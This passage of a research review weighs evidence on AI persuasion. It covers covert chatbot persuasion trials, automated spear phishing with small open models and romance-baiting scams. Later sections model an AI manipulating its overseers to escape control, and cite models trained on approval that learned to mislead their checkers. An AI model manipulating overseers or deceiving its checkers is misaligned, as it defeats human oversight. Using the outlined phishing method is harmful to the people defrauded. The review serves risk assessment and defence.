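An average effect near zero is reassuring about elections but much less so about fraud. Winning over one voter in 800 rarely changes a result, but a fraudster who emptied one savings account for every 800 calls might make a lot of money. The experiments also measured what campaign contact adds when voters can hear both sides. A caller who keeps the customer on the line and warns them not to tell anyone is trying to stop them from hearing another view.

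Kalla and Broockman's studies predate today's chatbots, which do better in surveys. Chen and colleagues found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chat of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, even among committed partisans. In both cases, however, the researchers had recruited the participants, so the models didn't have to find an occasion to talk about politics.

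### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot does have to find one. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment and were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, on any topic, for the next eight weeks.

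One group used an ordinary assistant. A second group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where this seemed natural, such as when someone asked about jobs or savings. A third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

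| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on attitudes was only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-percentage-point change was not. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

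Part of the explanation is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They had chosen basic income partly because it comes up easily; immigration featured in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

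Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was also small among people the arguments reached. Velez and colleagues estimate it at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If persuasion were simply proportional to the number of words, a covert argument should have an effect of

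0.36 × 54 / 212 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations

which is not far from the estimate. But the proportional rule can't be quite right either. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many of these conversations as those who gave it few, and were no more persuaded.

The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of a covert argument was 0.14. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, the open conversation's effect would fall to about 0.14, still four times the average effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

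Some users noticed a difference. Those in the covert group rated their assistant as more biased and more inclined to persuade than users of the ordinary assistant did, by about 0.12 to 0.13 points on five-point scales. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would probably have more effect, but more users would notice.

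The experiment had good access and almost no tuning. The researchers tested their instructions beforehand, but no optimiser adjusted the assistant during the eight weeks based on whose opinions had changed. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which may have made them wary. But many Americans probably have no firm views on basic income, which should have made them easier to persuade than on a more divisive issue.

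Training on user approval might even discourage open persuasion. When the researchers had a reward model score covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, it rated the covert ones 0.41 standard deviations higher. Optimising only for approval would tend to remove the arguments that change minds most.

### Whether AI gets past people's defences

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that vigilance may fail against chatbots because it developed for judging people. Someone who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, and someone who makes an effort to help usually cares at least a little. A language model is fluent and helpful whether or not its answer is right, and helping takes it no effort. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". They are real features of the system, so there is no pretence to detect, but they don't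 carry the information they would in a person.

Maynard argues that people discount advertisers' claims because they can tell the claims take little effort to make and can see what the advertiser wants. A chatbot's answer looks as though it took effort, and the chatbot has no obvious stake in being believed. A human flatterer, for example, usually wants something, and people may notice, but a chatbot that learned to flatter from users' ratings has no plan for them to notice.

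Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, but some findings fit it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages labeled as coming from AI were as persuasive as those labeled as coming from a human expert, although most participants believed the labels. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI. They may have assumed that AI was impartial.

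Other findings suggest that people can adjust. Velez and colleagues cite work by DiGiuseppe and Robison showing that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. They also cite an experiment by Orchinik and Rand in which a brief lesson about AI helped protect people from its political persuasion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, a study of 1,800 people in the United States and Britain, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) describe a penalty for campaigns that use AI to contact voters.

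Maynard allows for this. He notes that people learn much of their vigilance, as they learned to distrust advertising, and he expects the mechanisms he describes to matter less when someone has been warned, knows the subject well, faces an important decision or is comparing several sources. These conditions cover many of the decisions people care about most, but not a lonely user's conversations with one chatbot every evening, or a routine question whose answer nobody would think to check.

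The hypothesis is most convincing as an account of how people judge a source. A chatbot's manner is a poor guide to whether it is right, and labels alone don't seem to make people more careful. The hypothesis is less convincing as an explanation of why chatbots persuade people so well in experiments. The models' lead over champion debaters disappeared when the models had to write short messages at human speed. They were still language models, as fluent as before, but they could no longer make as many claims.

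### Receptors and reasons

"Receptor-level bias" describes the frog's ear and the wasp's antenna well, but it fits only a small part of human persuasion. A perturbed photograph should affect someone who speaks no English as much as anyone else, but a 200-word argument in English for abolishing the electoral college would have no effect on them.

By this test, the perturbed images are the only clear case of receptor-level bias among the human experiments. They had mostly small effects on people who had time to look, except when the changes were large enough to alter what the picture seemed to show. Trust in the top search result is a learned habit, and the pleasure of being told you are right depends on understanding what was said. Snap judgments of faces are closer to perception. They may affect whether people listen to someone, but they don't give people a claim to believe.

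The best-measured effects on opinions come from information, or what looks like information. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, facts and evidence increased the models' persuasiveness far more than details about the person did. The results of the covert experiment also fit this pattern, since a few passing sentences contain few claims. Argyle and colleagues found that their messages changed people's views on the issue in question but had weaker and less consistent effects on how much democratic respect people granted their political opponents. This fits too, because an argument about one subject gives people little reason to change their minds about another.

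Persuasion by information can still mislead people. Some of the models' claims were false, and people in the debating experiment could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Accepting specific, relevant claims usually serves people well, but it exposes them to false ones, just as accepting $20 bills in Hurd's city exposes people to counterfeits.

People can at least check whether a claim is true, which a warbler does not do with a call. A person can look the claim up, mention it to a friend or, if they have heard it before, remember that it turned out to be wrong. A system could also combine manipulation of early perception with argument, for example by using an optimiser to make a synthetic face look trustworthy and a language model to supply its words. None of the experiments described here tested that combination.

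## What follows for threats from small and narrow AI systems

A message that works on 1 person in 1,000 will persuade about 1,000 people if it is sent to a million, but it will probably fail on any particular person. A harmful system therefore needs less capability when any victim will do than when it must manipulate a specific person.

The table describes four threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause a harm, through what steps, and with what abilities.

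| Threat | Least the system must be able to do | What it gets from elsewhere | Effect needed to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud at scale | Write a plausible message from a few facts | Addresses, public data, and a fraudster to collect the money | Large, on a few people |
| Ranking that shifts behaviour as a side effect | Predict what people will click or watch | A huge audience and a record of its responses | Small, on many people |
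| A chatbot that drifts into exploiting a vulnerable minority | Hold a conversation and tell which users reward what | Training on users' approval | Large, on a few people |
| An AI that manipulates the people who oversee it | Find what works on a particular person who is on guard | Regular contact with that person | A specific act by that person |

### Fraud with small open models

Phishing means sending messages that pose as trustworthy to get people to open a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient, which used to be too much work to do for thousands of people. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models could do that work, with the staff of a German university as the recipients.

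The program searched the web for each employee's email address and downloaded the first five results. A model with 3 billion parameters picked out facts about the person, and one with 14 billion turned them into a profile. Another 14-billion-parameter model chose a fake sender and wrote the email. The two larger models slightly exceed the definition of "small" used here, but the whole process ran on a single graphics card.

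About half of the staff had public information online. These are the results for that half:

| Email | Delivered | Opened the link | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by the open models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by people | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

In Czybik and colleagues' study, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among staff who had public information online, from 5.9% for the two generic emails combined. Czybik and colleagues say it almost tripled the rate, but most people who received their generic emails had no such information online, and those people clicked less often. Some of the 1.8-fold increase may also come from the subject of the emails, since the generic ones were a survey invitation and a password warning.

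The open models were less than half as successful as the researcher, but far cheaper. They wrote to 4,010 people in about two days for $120, or 3 cents per email. At a click rate of 10%, each click costs about 30 cents. The researcher spent seven minutes on each recipient and had a click rate of 24.2%, so each click took about 29 minutes of skilled work.

Even this task requires a minimum capability. When the team tested models for choosing the sender, one with 1 billion parameters gave a usable answer for only 9% of targets. Small models also often wrote badly structured emails, so the team used examples from GPT-4o to train the model that wrote them. Some of that model's ability therefore came from a larger system, as with the small model that needed a version of GPT-4o to pick its replies.

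Personal details add little to political persuasion, but they can make a phishing email's story believable. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails that GPT-4o wrote using four increasing amounts of information about their jobs. Each increase raised by 28% the odds that they would choose to open the link, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). The workers knew that all the emails were fake, so this is weak evidence of how people respond to real ones. They also said that wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

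At the German university, the employees with the most public information clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% of those with the least. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details. People with long public profiles may also be more careful.

The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, which probably reduced clicks in the trial. The team had also arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, which may have increased them. The filter might not have mattered much, since it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the team tested it on them. A click is only the first step in a fraud, and nobody in the trial had to give up a password or money.

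### Fraud with larger models

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails that large commercial models researched and wrote to people around universities. These emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as an email by human experts, while an ordinary spam email got 12%. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which helps explain why the rates are so much higher than in the German trial. With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for the AI and expert emails could differ by more than 20 percentage points.

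Older people are frequent targets of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 108 older volunteers one to three AI-written emails each, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked a link.

Some frauds need weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting scams, a fraudster poses as a friend or lover and persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the Southeast Asian compounds that run these scams, many of whom had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust. They then handed each victim to senior staff, who got the money.

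Gressel and colleagues also had 22 volunteers text with a person and a language model for a week, without telling them that one partner was a model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of them and the human with 18%. The sample is small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Installing a free app is also much easier to agree to than handing over savings.

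Scammers divide their labour in a way that fits the distinction between persuading anyone and persuading someone in particular. Language models can take over much of the finding and befriending, a stage at which losing any one target matters little. The people interviewed said that compounds leave the final stage to their most skilled staff, because the victim may resist and a mistake wastes weeks of work.

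It is hard to tell how much AI has added to fraud so far. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), the FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related cases separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost in total, but victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI. These figures are also a poor measure of persuasive writing in particular, since KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists cloned voices and forged identity documents among the methods.

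### Harm as a side effect

A ranking system can do harm even when no one uses it to commit fraud. In field experiments on X, changing the order of posts slightly shifted some political attitudes, though not which party people supported.

Even a tiny effect on votes could matter in a close election. If a feed with 50 million users who vote made 1 in 1,000 of them switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 100,000 votes, because each of the 50,000 switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. No single user's behaviour would look unusual, so detecting the effect would require comparing large groups with different feeds, which usually only the platform can do.

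A chatbot trained on user approval could do more serious harm to far fewer people. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. Nobody knows how common such users are in reality. If a chatbot with 500 million users exploited 1 in 10,000 of them, it would harm 50,000 people. A random check would need to cover about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those harmed.

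### Manipulating an overseer

An AI system's overseers are the people who make decisions such as whether to release it, give it network access or shut it down. To escape their control, a system might need one of them to do something specific, such as ignore an alarm. That person may know the system well and expect it to try.

The system can try more than once, but an overseer can report it. Let p be the chance that an attempt works and r the chance that the overseer reports a failed one. If the first report ends the attempts, the chance that the system succeeds before then is

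p / (p + (1 − p)r)

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this is 0.001/0.1009, or about 1%. So an overseer who reports only one failed attempt in ten stops the system about 99% of the time. Reports hinder fraudsters less, because a warning from one recipient usually reaches few of the others.

Manipulating an overseer is also harder to practice. The adversary that steered players between two squares had trained against an imitation built from hundreds of people's games. No program can copy an individual overseer and test a million messages on the copy. A system could train on people in general, but it would still have to work out how this overseer differs from them, which seems to require the kind of understanding that the chick and the orchid lack.

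The task becomes easier if any one of many overseers will do. If a system has a 1% chance of persuading each of 50 people, and their responses are independent, its chance of persuading at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Manipulation also becomes easier if the system needs only routine approval. In the study by Wen and colleagues, models trained on approval learned to mislead the people who checked their answers. A model can learn this without planning, because training reinforces whatever the checkers rate highly. An overseer who would never hand over a password may still approve hundreds of ordinary outputs a week, and each decision can shape the model's training.

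### Would slightly better persuasion be enough?

Some writers on AI risk think modest abilities could be enough to do great damage. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered a future program that takes any conclusion and any audience and produces the arguments most likely to convince that audience. Such a program does not need general intelligence, and it does not need its own goals because its users supply them. They could also use it on themselves to strengthen what they already believe.

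Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true. The evidence so far roughly fits this. Chatbots have improved less gradually than he expected and can now out-argue champion debaters, but most of their persuasive effect fades within months.

The 2026 post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI that wanted power would not need to be vastly more persuasive than people, because ambitious people have taken over countries with only human powers of persuasion. The AI could back several human allies, keep helping those who made progress, and wait for a crisis. The post cites people who already act on behalf of chatbot personas as evidence that recruiting allies would be easy.

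The AI in this argument is only slightly superhuman at persuasion, but it is otherwise a superintelligence that can choose allies well, plan for years and recognise an opportunity. The argument therefore lowers the persuasiveness an AI needs to be a threat, but not the overall capability it needs, and gives little reason to fear a small model.

A comment on the post describes something closer to a low-capability threat, in which a likeable but not especially clever AI might win the devotion of several talented people, who would then do its planning. The commenter concedes that people with the most useful skills seem fairly resistant to getting attached to chatbots. Discussing the 2023 post *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, another commenter argues that a model need only apply the known techniques of demagogues and cult leaders to each person individually.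 That is plausible for some people, but the commenter gives no measurements, and Mercier's review of mass persuasion suggests that such techniques usually fail.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports the reply that societies adapt. An attacker can suddenly take control of a secure computer, whereas people notice strange events and push back. As a small example, staff at the German university clicked on the human-written generic email 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% for similar emails in 2024. Training may have helped, though holidays or unused accounts could also explain the drop. Adaptation takes time, and it does little for the first people a new trick reaches.

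Another reply is that rivals will have the same tools. If both sides in an election use equally persuasive models, much of their effect should cancel out. This doesn't help a fraud victim, because nobody is competing to send that person the opposite message at the same moment. It also doesn't help a lonely user who talks to only one chatbot.

Human persuasion may also be close to its limit. People have depended on persuading each other for a very long time, so evolution has probably made us much better at it than at mathematics, which would leave AI less room to surpass us. The AI's tie with the champion debaters at human speed partly supports this. But unlike a person, an AI could hold a million conversations at once for a few cents each.

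### How laws and companies measure the danger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

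6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³

This is about one-thirteenth of the threshold. With a reward model choosing its replies, the same model persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o. Microsoft's Phi-4, which wrote the phishing emails, is also far below the threshold. It has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

The threshold is easy to check before anyone uses a model and is a reasonable guide to general ability. But it is a poor guide to persuasiveness, and it does not reflect how many people a system reaches. The law partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and may consider the number of users, among other factors.

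Article 5 of the Act applies to AI systems of any size. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, and the Act's preamble says the company need not have intended the harm. A chatbot that learned from users' ratings to manipulate them could therefore fall under the ban. The ban would be much harder to apply to a ranking system that influences millions of people very slightly, because it would be hard to show that the system had impaired anyone's decision or caused significant harm.

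The same article also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Some of the users a chatbot might harm fit this description, but the list doesn't include loneliness or a weakness for flattery as such.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the largest models agree to assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, whether a system targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, on the grounds that this could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. But the code's safety chapter applies only to models that the law classes as posing systemic risk.

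Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises extra precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm at scale. The company said the change put its earlier manipulation research into practice.

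Experiments published in 2026 tested whether an AI model could manipulate about 10,000 people in Britain, India and the United States on public policy, finance and health. The model could change what people believed and did, but success in one area did not predict success in another. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it worked either. A company that only counts suspicious phrases in a model's output could therefore misjudge the danger, and test results from one setting may not apply to another.

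OpenAI did the opposite in April 2025 and removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The new version tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address it through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

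By that standard the decision is defensible. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, totaled about $21 billion. But a test designed for sudden catastrophes will miss harm that builds up from many separate cases, so a company that uses it needs other ways to find that harm. OpenAI's flattering update reached users in the same month as the decision.

### Safeguards beyond the model

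Developers usually try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. This works poorly against phishing because, as Heiding and colleagues note, a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. Filters that check a model's output have the same problem. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used filters. None of the conversations were flagged, because each message looked like ordinary friendliness. Anyone who downloads an open model can also retrain it or run it without a filter.

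Defenses that restrict access do not depend on which model the attacker uses. Heiding and Lermen recommend letting recipients verify who sent a message and requiring proof of identity from people who register web domains. Czybik and colleagues put the most emphasis on limiting the damage after someone clicks, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving each account access only to what it needs. One of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment, which it could do without knowing whether a person or a model had written to him.

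A company that runs a ranking system or chatbot controls the feedback, so it can change what the optimiser rewards. It can give less weight to clicks and approval, and measure later outcomes, such as whether users regret their decisions. It also needs to examine vulnerable groups separately. These changes don't affect fraudsters, who control their own systems' feedback and will reward whatever makes money.

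People can also get help spotting manipulation. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, it detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for a busy inbox. Warnings and training cost little, but results differ across studies on how much they help, and about one in ten of the German staff clicked on a personalised email even after being warned.

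Overseers are a small audience, so an organisation can give them much stronger protection. It can require two people to approve any dangerous step. If a system has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading each of them, and their judgments are independent, its chance of persuading both is 1 in 10,000. But if both read the same persuasive explanation, their judgments are not independent, and the second approval may add very little protection. The second person should therefore look at the evidence without seeing the system's explanation or talking to the system.
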